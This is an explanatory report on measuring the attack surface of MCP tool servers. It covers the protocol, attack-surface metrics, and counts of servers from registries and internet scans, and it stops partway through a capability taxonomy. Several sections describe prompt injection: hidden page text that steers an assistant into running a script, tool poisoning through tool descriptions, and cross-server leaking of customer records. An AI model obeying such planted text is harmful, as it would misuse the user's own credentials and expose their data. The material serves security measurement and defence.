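# Measuring the attack surface of deployed AI tool integrations

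## Tool-connected AI systems and what can go wrong with them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. To do anything else, such as open a file, search a database or send an email, it needs a tool, which is a function in another program that the model can trigger. A tool integration is a program or service that makes tools available to an AI system. Each new integration lets the system do more, but it also enlarges the system's attack surface, which is roughly the set of ways an attacker could send input to the system, take data from it or make it act.

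Most of the available measurements concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024. An integration built to the standard can connect to any AI application that supports MCP. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main official development kits.

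### How a model calls a tool

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in MCP. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. It keeps the conversation, passes text to and from the model, and enforces any consent rules. The server is the program that offers the tools. The host creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and each client communicates only with its own server.

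Take an invented server that a small company runs for its support staff. It offers five tools:

| Tool | Input | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `search_docs` | a search phrase | returns passages from the company's product manuals |
| `fetch_url` | a web address | returns the text of the page at that address |
| `write_file` | a file name and some text | saves the text in a shared folder |
| `query_customers` | a city or a name | returns matching customer records, with emails and phone numbers |
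| `run_script` | the text of a script | runs the script on the server's machine and returns the output |

Suppose an employee asks the assistant how many customers the company has in Leeds. Until July 2026, the client and server had to complete a handshake before any tool could run to find the answer. The Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) prescribes three messages for this handshake. The client sends an `initialize` request with its protocol version, optional features and name. The server replies with the same information about itself. The client then confirms with an `initialized` notification, and ordinary requests can start.

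The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's features, and a client can learn a server's features beforehand by sending a `server/discover` request, which the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires every server to support. Both forms are in use. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the official TypeScript kit still performs the 2025 handshake unless the developer opts in to the new revision. Anyone counting servers has to allow for both, because a scanner that sends only `initialize` can miss a server that accepts only the newer form.

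Next the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns one entry for each tool. The entry for the customer lookup might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "query_customers",
  "description": "Look up customer records by city or by name.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string" },
      "name": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

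The name identifies the tool, and the description is written in ordinary language for the model to read. The input schema specifies which arguments the tool accepts and their types. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the host gathers the entries from all connected servers into one list for the model. The model reads the question and the list, then produces a request to use `query_customers` with the city set to Leeds. The client sends this to the server as a `tools/call` request, the server runs the lookup, and the host adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then writes its answer or requests another tool.

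Some details of these messages affect security directly. The staff member never named a tool; the model selected one. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but the protocol cannot force a host to request approval. Two companies could connect the same server to different hosts, one that requests approval before every script runs and one that never does, and someone examining only the server would not see the difference.

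The list of tools a server returns can vary with the credentials on the request, so an outsider may get a shorter list than an employee. This exchange includes no check that a tool's description matches its code. Servers can also attach annotations, which are extra fields describing how a tool behaves. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

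### Local servers and servers on a network

The same messages can travel in two ways. In the first, called stdio in MCP (short for "standard input and output"), the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine. The two programs exchange one message per line over the subprocess's input and output streams (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design*, a study of internet-facing MCP servers, that the server therefore runs under the user's identity, inherits the user's files and environment, and cannot be reached from remote networks.

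A server that uses HTTP, the protocol of the web, is an independent process with an address, and many clients can connect to it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that a stdio server is inside the host's trust boundary, while an HTTP server needs the same login checks, access controls and secure connections as any web application.

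A server that uses HTTP instead of stdio can still run locally, for example on a laptop. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends that such a server accept connections only from the same machine, because a server that listens on every network interface may be open to everyone on the office network. It also requires all HTTP servers to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the website a request came from. Without that check, an attacker can use DNS rebinding, in which a web page makes its own domain name point at the visitor's machine so that the visitor's browser delivers the page's requests to the local server. Authentication, meaning a check on who is calling, is recommended but not required.

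### What "attack surface" means

The formal idea of an attack surface is older than AI tools. In 2003, *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed comparing the security of two versions of a system by counting opportunities for attack. The paper avoided two more obvious measures. Counting known bugs misses undiscovered bugs and treats a trivial bug like a disastrous one, and counting published security bulletins ignores how a particular machine is configured.

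"Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces" counts a system's features under three headings: the targets an attacker wants to control and the resources that help them do so, the channels used to reach them, and the access rights that apply. Howard had earlier listed 17 such features of Windows, including open network connections and enabled guest accounts. When three more were added to the list, the default installation of Windows Server 2003 scored well below earlier versions. Turning on Microsoft's web server raised the score of Windows NT 4.0 sharply but that of Windows Server 2003 only slightly, which matched anecdotal evidence about how secure the versions were.

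Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, in *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, made the counting more exact. Their attack surface has three parts:

- the entry points and exit points, which are the functions through which data comes into the system from outside or leaves it;
- the channels, which are the connections that an attacker can use to reach the system;
- the untrusted data items, which are stored items such as files or database records that outsiders can write and the system later reads, or the other way round.

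All five tools on the support server are entry points because they take arguments. `fetch_url` is an entry point in a second way, because it brings in the text of a page that a stranger may have written. It is also an exit point, because a web address can contain data, so requesting a page can send information out. The channel is the HTTP address or, for a local installation, the pair of streams. The untrusted data items include the shared folder, and the customer database if customers type their own names into a web form.

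Manadhata and colleagues weight each of these parts by the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort the attacker needs to use it. For a function, they estimate damage from the privileges it runs with and effort from the access rights a caller must hold. They then add up the ratios separately for functions, channels and data items.

A calculation with made-up scores shows how the ratio works and how sensitive it is to the scores chosen. The five tools have damage scores from 1 for `search_docs` to 5 for `run_script`, in the order of the table. The effort score is 1 if anyone with the address can call the tools and 5 if a caller needs a staff login. Without a login, the ratios add up to 15. Deleting `run_script` reduces the total to 10, while adding a login instead reduces it to 3, so the login looks like the better remedy. If the damage score for `run_script` is 100 instead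 of 5, the total without a login is 110. Adding a login reduces that to 22, while deleting the tool reduces it to 10, so deletion now looks better. The order of the tools from least to most dangerous is the same in both cases, so ranking them by danger isn't enough to choose between the remedies.

Howard and colleagues meant such scores only for comparing similar systems that face the same threats, and they considered it an advantage that the method assigns no probability to an attack. *Attack Surface Definitions*, a later literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and Williams, found that 71% of papers neither defined "attack surface" nor cited a definition. The meanings it collected ranged from a list of features to the set of exposed vulnerabilities, so two surveys using those two meanings would count different things.

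### A tool with no bug in it

A capability is what a tool can do when it works as intended. For example, the support server's `query_customers` tool can return every customer's email address, whether it runs on a locked-down laptop or on the open internet. Access refers to who can make the tool do this.

If the programmer of `write_file` forgot to check file names, a name beginning with `../` might place a file outside the shared folder. This is a weakness, a feature of code or configuration that could make an attack possible. An attacker may be unable to use it, for instance because the operating system stops the server from writing anywhere else. If a tester sends such a name and the file lands outside the folder, the weakness is a vulnerability, because somebody has shown that an attacker can use it. The tester's request is an exploit. If an outsider later sends the same request to the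 company's real server and overwrites its settings, that is an incident. Risk is a judgment that combines how likely a future incident is with how much harm it would do. A server that has an obvious vulnerability but holds only test data can carry less risk than a well-written server that holds medical records.

Definitions of "vulnerability" also vary. Howard and colleagues include any error or weakness in design, implementation or operation, whether or not anyone has shown how to exploit it. Counts based on their definition will usually be larger than counts that require a demonstrated exploit.

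`run_script` is the difficult case because it is the tool an attacker would most like to have, even though it works as intended. If somebody sends it a script that deletes the shared folder, it deletes the shared folder. Howard and colleagues formally define a vulnerability as a difference between what a system can actually do and what its designers intended it to do. `run_script`, taken by itself, has no such difference, so a bug count would be zero.

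One reply is that the fault lies in the access, because the designers intended only staff to run scripts. This explains the case where a stranger calls the tool, but it fits less well when a staff member's own assistant calls it with that person's valid login after reading something misleading. In that case the access is also as intended, and somebody has used a powerful capability for the wrong purpose.

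The attack-surface approach counts features an attacker could use, whether or not they contain a bug. Howard counted an enabled guest account on Windows even though it worked as designed. By this measure, every useful tool adds to the total, and the safest server is one that offers nothing. The total therefore makes little sense as a verdict on a server, but it is useful for comparing alternatives. If support staff only ever run the same three scripts, a tool that runs only those three would do the job with a much smaller attack surface than a more general tool.

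### Two routes to the same tool

Padilla describes an MCP server as both a network service and an interface through which an AI system acts. An attacker can target it as either one.

In the direct route, the attacker treats the server as a network service. They find its address, send `tools/list` to see what it offers, and send `tools/call` to use it. No AI model takes part. The sender can enter any client name, and a correctly formed message does not prove that a model chose the call or that a person approved it.

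Zhou and colleagues found a real example while examining servers that required no login. Most of those they looked at were test or demonstration deployments with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a customer-management system that a company had meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query over 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. They reported it, and it was listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In the terms above, the lookup was the capability and the missing login was the vulnerability. There was also an incident if someone had already exploited the missing login, but the finding doesn't show whether anyone had.

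The other route goes through a model that already has permission to call the tools. The attacker never contacts the server, but puts instructions in text that the model will read, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, the staff member might ask the assistant to summarise a supplier's web page that contains a sentence telling the assistant to run a certain script. The sentence is in white letters on a white background, so the staff member can't see it, but `fetch_url` returns it with the rest of the page. The model receives the page and the staff member's question as text in the same context. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, it requests `run_script`, and the client forwards the call with the staff member's credentials.

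Tool poisoning is prompt injection hidden in a tool's own name or description. It takes effect before any tool is called, because descriptions reach the model with the `tools/list` reply. Padilla traces several kinds of vulnerability to models reading these descriptions as trusted context. The harm can also spread from one server to another. Suppose the staff member connects a second server, a weather forecast service from a public registry. Its description contains an instruction to include some customer records with every request "for accuracy". The model can pass those records to the weather server because the host has put both servers' tools into one list. This can happen even though MCP's design keeps servers from reading the whole conversation or looking into each other, and the weather server never contacts the customer database.

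This route requires more to go right for the attacker. The model must read the planted text and obey it, the host must allow the tool call, and a tool useful to the attacker must be available. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of public MCP tools, notes that an AI agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with tools) is more likely to encounter planted instructions if it can read the open web, and can act on them only if it has tools to do so.

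A defence against one route may do nothing about the other. A login requirement stops strangers from calling the server but doesn't stop a misled assistant that is already logged in. Running the server over stdio takes it off the network, but the assistant on the same laptop can still read a hostile web page and then call `run_script` with all the user's rights. Asking the staff member to approve each script may catch a misled assistant, but it won't block a stranger who sends requests straight to an open address, because the approval step is part of the host, which the stranger bypasses. An attacker could also combine the two routes by using an exposed `write_file` to leave a document in the shared folder for somebody's assistant to read later.

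The two routes also require different evidence. A researcher can test whether the direct route is open by sending the server a request and checking the response. The second route depends on which host and model people connect to the server, what outside text the model reads, and whether anyone approves the model's calls. Most of this can't be observed from the server.

Researchers have staged both kinds of attack on systems they built or configured themselves. These demonstrations show that a planted sentence can lead to stolen records with a particular model, set of tools and permissions, but they do not show how common those conditions are. A survey can measure this by defining a population of real systems and counting how many offer a tool like `run_script`, how many let a stranger call it, and how many give the same model both a way to read hostile text and a way to do harm.

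## Which systems count as deployed, and how long the count holds

Researchers who survey MCP use "deployed" and similar words to mean different things. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes 16,356 servers as deployed, meaning that the researchers deployed them in their own containers. Padilla describes 640 servers as "production", meaning that they answered a request on the public internet. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) asks how common weaknesses are in the servers that users install, but counts entries in a public registry, whether or not anyone has installed them.

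These words cover at least five populations. Suppose the support company from the previous section publishes its server's code and adds an entry to a registry. The server now belongs in the first row of this table, but it may not belong in the others.

| Population | A server belongs if | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | a registry or directory has an entry for it | What could a user find and install, and how does the offer change? |
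| Able to run | someone other than the developer can start it and get a list of tools back | How do the tools behave in a laboratory? |
| Reachable | it answers MCP requests at a public internet address | What can a stranger contact directly? |
| Installed | somebody has added it to the configuration of an AI application | Which tools are available to the same model? |
| Called | a model has requested one of its tools | How much do people rely on it, and for what? |

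A count based on registries or public addresses can miss a company's internal server that handles calls all day. A registry count can also include a hobby project that has been listed for a year without anyone running it.

Which population matters depends on the attack. If a stranger sends requests straight to a server, it is the reachable population. If the attack goes through a model, the installed population matters more, because the planted text and the harmful tool have to be in the same model's context. Most of the data, however, cover listed servers, mainly because data on them are the easiest to collect.

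### From a registry entry to running code

Kraishan's registry harvest is the tidiest of the collections because it covers one list in one snapshot. In August 2026 Kraishan read all 727 pages of the public MCP registry and collected 72,606 version records belonging to 21,643 servers. Each record holds the server's description, the software packages to install and any web address where the server runs. The registry's format has no field for tools, so Kraishan had to fetch source code to see which ones the servers offered.

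That step lost a third of the registry. Only 17,190 entries gave a usable GitHub address. Of those, 2,548 no longer resolved and 289 failed for other reasons, which left 14,353 servers, or 66.3% of the registry. Kraishan leaves the missing servers out of every percentage instead of assuming they are clean. This seems right, but it means the results describe only open-source servers on GitHub. A hosted service can be listed in the registry, but the scan misses it if its code is private. Most of the scanned servers are also obscure. The median server had one star (a bookmark from a GitHub user), and 7,156 had none.

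Third-party marketplaces are messier. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) crawled six of them between July and September 2025 for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol*. They merged entries that matched on repository address, name, description, author and licence, then excluded repositories with only an initial commit, forks with no commits of their own, unmodified templates, and projects whose last commit was more than 12 months old. These exclusions removed 52.4% of the 16,950 server entries, leaving 8,060. In MCP Market, a large directory, only 26.4% of entries remained. The paper's combined totals for servers and clients differ between sections (17,630 entries in one and 17,313 in another), so the share removed should be reported only as "about half".

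Guo and colleagues call the discarded entries "invalid or low-value", but these can still do harm, because someone can install an abandoned server whose flaws nobody will fix. The rules also flag projects with fewer than five source files for review, which could include the five-tool support server, since it would fit in one file. A manual check of 500 entries found the filter 93.5% accurate at spotting invalid servers. However, Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% of the servers they kept had been inactive for over a year. That figure is hard to explain, because the filter should have removed those servers and MCP itself was less than ten months old when the crawl ended.

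Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, began with a similar number of records (17,972, from GitHub and four marketplaces) and kept 10,121 (56%). They dropped 3,699 because the link was dead or the code had no recognisable way to start a server, 3,450 because the server had no tools, and 702 as duplicates. This filter keeps unmaintained projects with working tools, which Guo and colleagues' filter removes. The paper came out in November 2026, but the records date from April to July 2025.

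None of this shows that a server runs. To find out, Wu and colleagues built a collection called MCPZoo. They gathered 129,059 listings from eight directories by December 2025, then removed forks, mirrors and copies, which left 56,053 servers. To remove these duplicates, they cleaned up the repository addresses, converted text from the code and configuration files into numerical vectors to compare servers for similarity, and kept one server from each cluster of near-identical ones.

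An automated agent then tried to package each server as a Docker image, which bundles a program with everything it needs. The agent read the code, guessed the settings and attempted a build. If the build failed, it read the error log, changed the configuration and tried again, up to a limit. Even after a successful build, a container can start and then stop because a setting is missing or a file path exists only on the developer's laptop. Wu and colleagues therefore checked that the container kept working and that the server answered basic MCP requests, such as a request for its list of tools. Of the distinct servers, 16,356 (29%) passed.

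By July 2026 the same group reported a much higher runnable share. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) lists 113,927 servers in total, 64,611 unique ones, and more than 37,288 that support testing while running. If the 37,288 are all distinct, 58% of distinct servers run. If they include copies, the share is 33% of the full total, compared with 13% on the same basis in December. Either way, the runnable share at least doubled in about seven months. This share depends partly on how much effort researchers put into getting servers to run. Much of the gain probably came from the group's multi-agent system, which repairs faults in the running server as well as in the build, since developers are unlikely to have become twice as careful in that time.

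Laboratory collections of runnable servers may contain too many simple demonstration servers and too few that could do real damage, although nobody has measured by how much. A server that adds two numbers starts without any help, but one that connects to a company's database needs an address and a password, which no build agent can guess.

Directories list only projects that people submit or a crawler finds, so some researchers search code directly. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for field names in the files developers use to publish MCP servers, and a second code index for lines that import an MCP development kit. Together with five directories and six package registries, these searches produced 78,302 candidate projects in June 2026. The team has not yet measured how many of the candidates are servers. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on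 GitHub* (Toeppe and colleagues, 2026) was much stricter. It contains 2,297 verified repositories, sorted into clients, servers, and gateways that relay traffic between them.

Listing counts depend mostly on how many lists each team read and how aggressively it merged duplicates, so putting them in date order does not measure growth. *A Large-Scale Evolvable Dataset for Model Context Protocol Ecosystem and Security Analysis* (Lin, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports about 14,000 servers in June 2025, mainly from a single registry. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports 67,057 entries from six registries that October. The MCPZoo total then fell from 129,059 to 113,927 while its number of distinct servers rose, and Kraishan's later count is only 21,643.

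### From a candidate address to a live server

Finding servers on the internet starts with guesses about where they are, and certificate logs are one source of those guesses. When a website gets the certificate that lets browsers connect to it securely, the issuer normally publishes that certificate, including the site's name, in a public log. If the support company gets a certificate for `mcp-support.example.com`, anyone who searches the logs for "mcp" can find the name, even if the server requires a login. The same search would miss a name like `tools.example.com`. Padilla searched the logs and ten other sources, including package registries, MCP directories, a site that hosts AI applications, and web addresses in the instructions that developers post with their code.

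Internet-wide scanning can find servers that have no published name. Firms such as Shodan and FOFA connect to very large numbers of internet addresses and keep a searchable index of those that respond. Zhou and colleagues searched both indexes for traces of MCP, such as the header `mcp-session-id` or the text `tools/list`, and excluded ordinary web pages. After merging results with the same address and port, they had 28,715 candidates.

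A trace in an index may be months old or come from a page that only mentions MCP. Zhou and colleagues therefore sent each candidate the `initialize` request that opens the older MCP handshake and kept those that returned a valid reply with MCP features. This left 7,973 live servers, or 28% of the candidates. The other 20,742 may have gone offline, blocked the probe or never been MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of the confirmed servers and found one mistake, which suggests that false positives are rare but doesn't show how many live servers the probe rejected.

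Even the 7,973 contain repeats. Zhou and colleagues checked 1,118 of them by hand to prepare for login tests and removed 387 as the same service under another address or as multiple copies of one installation. If the same share of all 7,973 are repeats, there are about 5,200 separate services. The share may differ across the full set, because the 1,118 all support one way of logging in.

A third scanning firm, which built its own MCP probe, published larger numbers in Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Here are the internet counts in order of date:

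| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Censys | 12,520 | services that answered without a login, at 8,758 IP addresses |
| 1 May | Padilla, from a search of the Censys index | about 21,000 | matches in the same index |
| 6 May | Censys | over 21,000 | update to the April count |
| May (publication) | Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | confirmed servers, with or without a login |
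| 15 July | Padilla | 72 | servers confirmed in a trial run |
| 18 July | Padilla | 140 | confirmed servers |
| 21 July | Padilla | 464 | confirmed servers |
| 24 July | Padilla | 296 | confirmed servers |

The 12,520 and the 21,000 are both real Censys figures. Censys started collecting MCP data only on 24 April, counted 12,520 services four days later, and added a note on 6 May that the total had passed 21,000. Padilla dates the search behind the larger figure to 1 May, which fits that timeline. The increase of two thirds in eight days is mostly the result of a new scanner still working its way around the internet, so 12,520 is not a suitable starting point for a growth curve. The breakdown of what the servers do is based on the smaller, earlier set.

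The 21,000 reachable services and the 21,643 servers in the official registry are close in number only by coincidence, and the two groups may have little in common. In the registry, 73.1% of version records name a package to install and only 35.9% give a remote address, so a scanner would never detect the typical entry.

The gap between Censys and Zhou and colleagues is harder to explain. Some of it comes from the unit of counting. One address and port can serve several hostnames, and Censys counts the services behind them separately, while Zhou and colleagues merge them. Of the 12,520 services Censys counted, 4,823 can be reached only with a hostname. It is another coincidence that the remaining 7,697 are close to the 7,973 servers in the smaller study, because about six in ten of those servers had some form of login, and Censys counted only services that its probe could enter without one.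 Censys found 12,520 open services, compared with 3,233 in the smaller study. The search terms probably explain a good part of this difference, since Zhou and colleagues never contacted a server that didn't match one of them.

Many of the services are copies. Censys compared the set of tool names on each service and found that 6,043 services had a unique set, 5,336 shared theirs with at least one other, and 1,141 completed the handshake but offered nothing. One family of 319 services, each named after a different local area, had identical tools. One IP address hosted 177 services.

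Whether to merge the 319 copies depends on the question. To study how developers design servers, researchers should count them once, as MCPZoo's clustering would. But every copy should count when measuring how many entry points are open to an attacker, because each is a separate installation that may hold separate data.

A handshake also can't distinguish a working server from a fake one. Censys found a server named `prod-corp-mcp-server` that offered what looked like production settings and access keys, and concluded that it was most likely a honeypot (a decoy set up to attract attackers) or an invented test system. Censys never called any of the tools it counted, so its total includes services that advertise `shell_exec` whether or not they can run a command.

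### Installed servers and called servers

AI applications usually list their MCP servers in a configuration file, and some developers publish this file with their project's code. Tounoussi and colleagues used these files to measure actual use more closely than any registry allows. They searched public code for signs that a project connects to MCP servers and found 16,165 repositories. They then requested twelve standard file paths, such as `.mcp.json`, from each repository and read the files they found.

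The files contained 9,200 declarations, each naming a server and usually the command that starts it. Tounoussi and colleagues matched 5,975 of these to known server projects, which gave 5,138 distinct pairs of repository and server. For example, the configuration file of RedisInsight, a public database tool, declares `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`, the reference MCP server for GitHub. Unlike a list of servers, data like these could show which servers developers connect to the same model.

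The numbers are small, and a declaration shows only that someone configured a server, not that a model ever used it. Personal settings normally stay on the user's machine, so the sample leans towards teams that publish their development setup. The matching rules left 3,225 declarations (35%) unmatched. Some of these are surely matching failures, since nobody has yet tested the rules for accuracy. Others may point to servers that appear in no directory, such as a script in the same repository or a company's own server. If a third of the servers were missing from the directories even among developers who publish their configuration, the directories would be a poor guide to what companies run in private.

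There is even less evidence about which servers models actually call, because the records of tool calls belong to whoever runs the host or the server. Guo and colleagues note that two directories, PulseMCP and Smithery, publish usage figures, but these cover only the usage each directory can track. Download counts are a weak substitute. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users can't be worked out from the official kits' half a billion monthly downloads. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) instead collects open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. This can show how developers write the connecting side, but not how often anyone's assistant makes a call.

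### How much registry entries change

A count is out of date as soon as the servers behind it change, and registries keep enough history to measure part of this change. Of the 21,643 servers in Kraishan's snapshot, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared the descriptions, packages and remote addresses in 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions. The record counts imply about 51,000 pairs, so roughly a quarter seem to be missing from the comparison. Of the 8,900 servers, 4,547 (51.1%) had changed at least one of the three fields.

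Kraishan sorts the changes into three types. An additive change offers something new alongside the old, and 21.0% of the servers had one. A breaking change withdraws a package or an address, and 15.7% had one. A silent change keeps every identifier the same but changes its meaning or destination, and 40.6% had at least one.

The 40.6% figure sounds worse than it is because it includes a lot of harmless editing. Every edit to a description counts as a silent change, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or rewrites what the server claims to do. Of the servers with a silent change, 3,242, or about nine in ten, had edited their descriptions. These descriptions are the registry's short summaries of whole servers. The registry doesn't store the tool descriptions that a model reads, so a developer could poison a tool by adding hidden instructions to its description without causing any change that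 Kraishan could detect.

More seriously, 370 servers, or 4.2%, moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. The support company's server would be counted among them if it started on a free hosting platform and later moved to the company's own domain. So would a server whose new owner redirected it to collect other people's data, a trick known as a rug pull. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the moves were malicious and thinks that most were routine. But the registry data look the same in both cases, and MCP has no mechanism for telling users who have already installed a server that it has moved. The 4.2% is a share of all servers, including those without a remote address, so the share among servers that have one must be higher.

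Both percentages apply only to servers with more than one version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers had changed and 1.7% had moved to another host. These shares will probably rise as servers with a single version publish a second.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan takes this to mean that what a user checked at installation describes, at the median, a server that had already changed the same day. The figure could equally reflect developers who publish an entry, notice a mistake and publish again within the hour. In that case, servers would change most right after publication, before many people have installed them. A few servers were also published far more often than the rest, one of them 1,159 times, but limiting each server to 20 comparisons barely altered the share that moved host.

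Servers with a silent change had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's code scan. Kraishan thinks both come from immature development practices, and the association alone doesn't show that the changes are dangerous in themselves.

### Did four in ten servers vanish in three days?

Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on the live internet on 21 July, 193 did not appear on 24 July. Padilla calls this 41.6% churn and takes it as a sign of a habit of quick deployment without security review. The other runs suggest that much of the change occurred because the scan itself was inconsistent.

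Padilla's list of candidate addresses grew only modestly, from 3,485 on 18 July to 3,948 on 21 July and 4,110 on 24 July. The share that turned out to be live servers rose from 4.0% to 11.8%, then fell to 7.2%. The number of candidates therefore doesn't explain the swings in the confirmed total.

At least 56% of the servers confirmed on 18 July were missing from the run three days later, even though that run found more than three times as many servers. All four runs together confirmed 640 different servers. The runs on 21 and 24 July accounted for 489 of these, made up of 464 from 21 July and 25 more that the 24 July run added. The remaining 151 appeared only on 15 or 18 July. The 15 July run confirmed just 72 servers, so at least 79 of the 151 came from the 18 July run, which confirmed 140 in total.

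The same totals also imply that at least 403 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July had not appeared in either earlier run, yet at most 25 new ones appeared over the following three days. Real turnover would require hundreds of servers to come online between 18 and 21 July while most of the earlier ones disappeared, and then new arrivals to nearly stop. A change in the scanner's sources, settings or network conditions is a much simpler explanation. Padilla says the 15 July run was a trial with fewer sources, but this doesn't explain the jump between 18 and 21 July.

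A live server could have failed the check for several reasons. Padilla's scanner timed out each connection after ten seconds, and free hosting platforms often put idle programs to sleep and take a while to wake them. A platform could also have throttled the scanner. A server would have dropped out of the count if its owner had secured it with a login between runs. Padilla lists restarts of hosted applications and developers' laptops going offline among the likely causes, and a server affected by either may well be back the next day.

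There is some evidence that the losses weren't random. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical on 21 July, 9 (22%) were missing three days later, compared with 43% of the rest. Critical servers may last longer, as Padilla suggests, or they may run on machines that answer probes more reliably, in which case the difference would again come from measurement. Retrying the 193 missing addresses several times, from more than one network, would have largely settled the question, but Padilla doesn't report doing so. For now, 41.6% is best read as an upper limit on the share of the 464 servers that had permanently disappeared by 24 July.

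This affects the server count as well as the churn figure. A single-day scan probably undercounts the servers that are usually available. Adding up several runs, as Padilla did to reach 640, counts servers that may never have all been online at once.

These scans all took place before the revision of 28 July and used the older handshake, which that revision removed. Someone who repeats the same scan in 2027 could miss servers that have upgraded and wrongly report that MCP servers are disappearing.

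### Servers and tools outside every count

Private company servers are missing from all of these collections because nobody adds them to a public registry, their code is in private repositories, and firewalls block scanners. They show up only when something goes wrong, as with the open customer database that Zhou and colleagues found.

An internet scan can count the internal servers that companies have exposed by mistake, but it can't measure what fraction of all internal servers they make up, because it misses the well-protected ones. To find that fraction, researchers would have to inventory servers from inside a sample of companies, for example by collecting configuration files from staff computers or scanning internal networks. An internet scan also can't detect servers that run on a user's own machine over stdio, which Padilla thinks may be the majority of all MCP servers in use.

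Other tool connections don't use MCP. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Custom GPT actions let a customised version of ChatGPT send requests to an outside web service. Self-hosted agents, which people run on their own machines, often come with built-in tools for files and shell commands. Any of these can give a model the equivalent of the support server's `run_script`, and none needs an MCP registry entry or a program that answers an MCP handshake. Counting them would require different lists and probes, such as skill-sharing directories or the network signatures of particular agent programs.

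The boundary between MCP and other kinds of tool integration is also moving. Zhou and colleagues read Anthropic's recent guidance as favouring skills and command-line tools for local tasks, and MCP for remote services. If the support company followed that advice and replaced its script-running server with a skill that runs the same scripts, every count of MCP servers that included it would fall by one, but the assistant could still do everything it could do before.

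## Classifying what the tools can do

Once researchers have a list of servers, they have to work out what each one lets a model do. Christiaan Beek, a security researcher, attempted this in *Everyone Says AI Is Insecure, So I Measured It*, published on the technology site HackerNoon on 7 February 2026 under the username christiaanb33k. Beek thought that most warnings about AI tools came from hypothetical cases and deliberately unsafe demonstrations, and wanted to count what real servers offer. The security company Rapid7 has a shorter version of the article on its blog.

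### The HackerNoon survey

Beek's survey had five steps:

1. Find repositories on GitHub whose code imports an MCP development kit.
2. Try to start each server, and discard those that fail.
3. Extract the tools and input schemas from the servers that run, and scan them with open-source and in-house programs.
4. Classify each tool by what it can do, whether or not it has a known vulnerability.
5. Rank the servers by how many capabilities they have and of what type.

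Because of the fourth step, the support server's `run_script` would count even if its code were flawless. Beek used six classes and reported how common they were in words:

| Capability class | Reported frequency |
|---|---|
| Filesystem access (reading or writing files) | Medium |
| HTTP requests (fetching web addresses) | Medium |
| Database queries | Low |
| Orchestration (planning, or chaining other tools) | Occasional |
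| Process execution (running commands or scripts) | Rare |
| Read-only search | None given |

The main finding was that arbitrary code execution, listed in the table as "process execution", was the least common capability. The Rapid7 version presents this as a sign that real deployments are less reckless than some accounts suggest.

It is hard to know how far to trust these findings, because neither version gives the number of servers or the date of the scan. "Rare" could mean 1% of servers or 10%, or it could be a share of tools. Beek gives no frequency for read-only search, so a reader can't confirm even the order of the classes. He also leaves out the classification rules, the names of the in-house scanners and the list of servers. The Rapid7 version refers readers to the HackerNoon article for the data sets, but that article doesn't include any.

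A count of capabilities doesn't measure how well they are protected. If one server in a hundred offers `run_script` and lets anyone call it, the capability is rare but completely unprotected. The HackerNoon article's count therefore doesn't support its description of command execution as the least common "high-impact security vulnerability", or its suggestion that input checks and sandboxes may work better than people think.

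The second step also shapes the sample. In *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study that tried to start 7,222 local servers, 86.3% of those written in Python started, compared with 23.5% of those in Go and 11.9% of those in Rust. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) argues that every workaround, whether repairing the servers or using popular ones instead, also selects the sample. For code execution, discarding servers that fail to start probably biases the sample against Beek's result. A tool that runs scripts on its own machine needs no password to start, unlike a database connector, so the discarding would make code execution look more common than it is.

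### Perception, reasoning and action

Stein's study, which the UK AI Security Institute published in March 2026, is much larger and better documented. Stein collected candidate servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry, then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each project's README file (the introductory page of a code repository). The model rejected projects that weren't MCP servers and listed the tools the README described. This left 19,388 servers and 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. It was the largest such collection at the time, but *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) has since extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from source code.

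The same model then sorted each tool by its direct impact, using categories from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation:

- Perception tools read or search for information.
- Reasoning tools plan, calculate or manage the agent's own memory.
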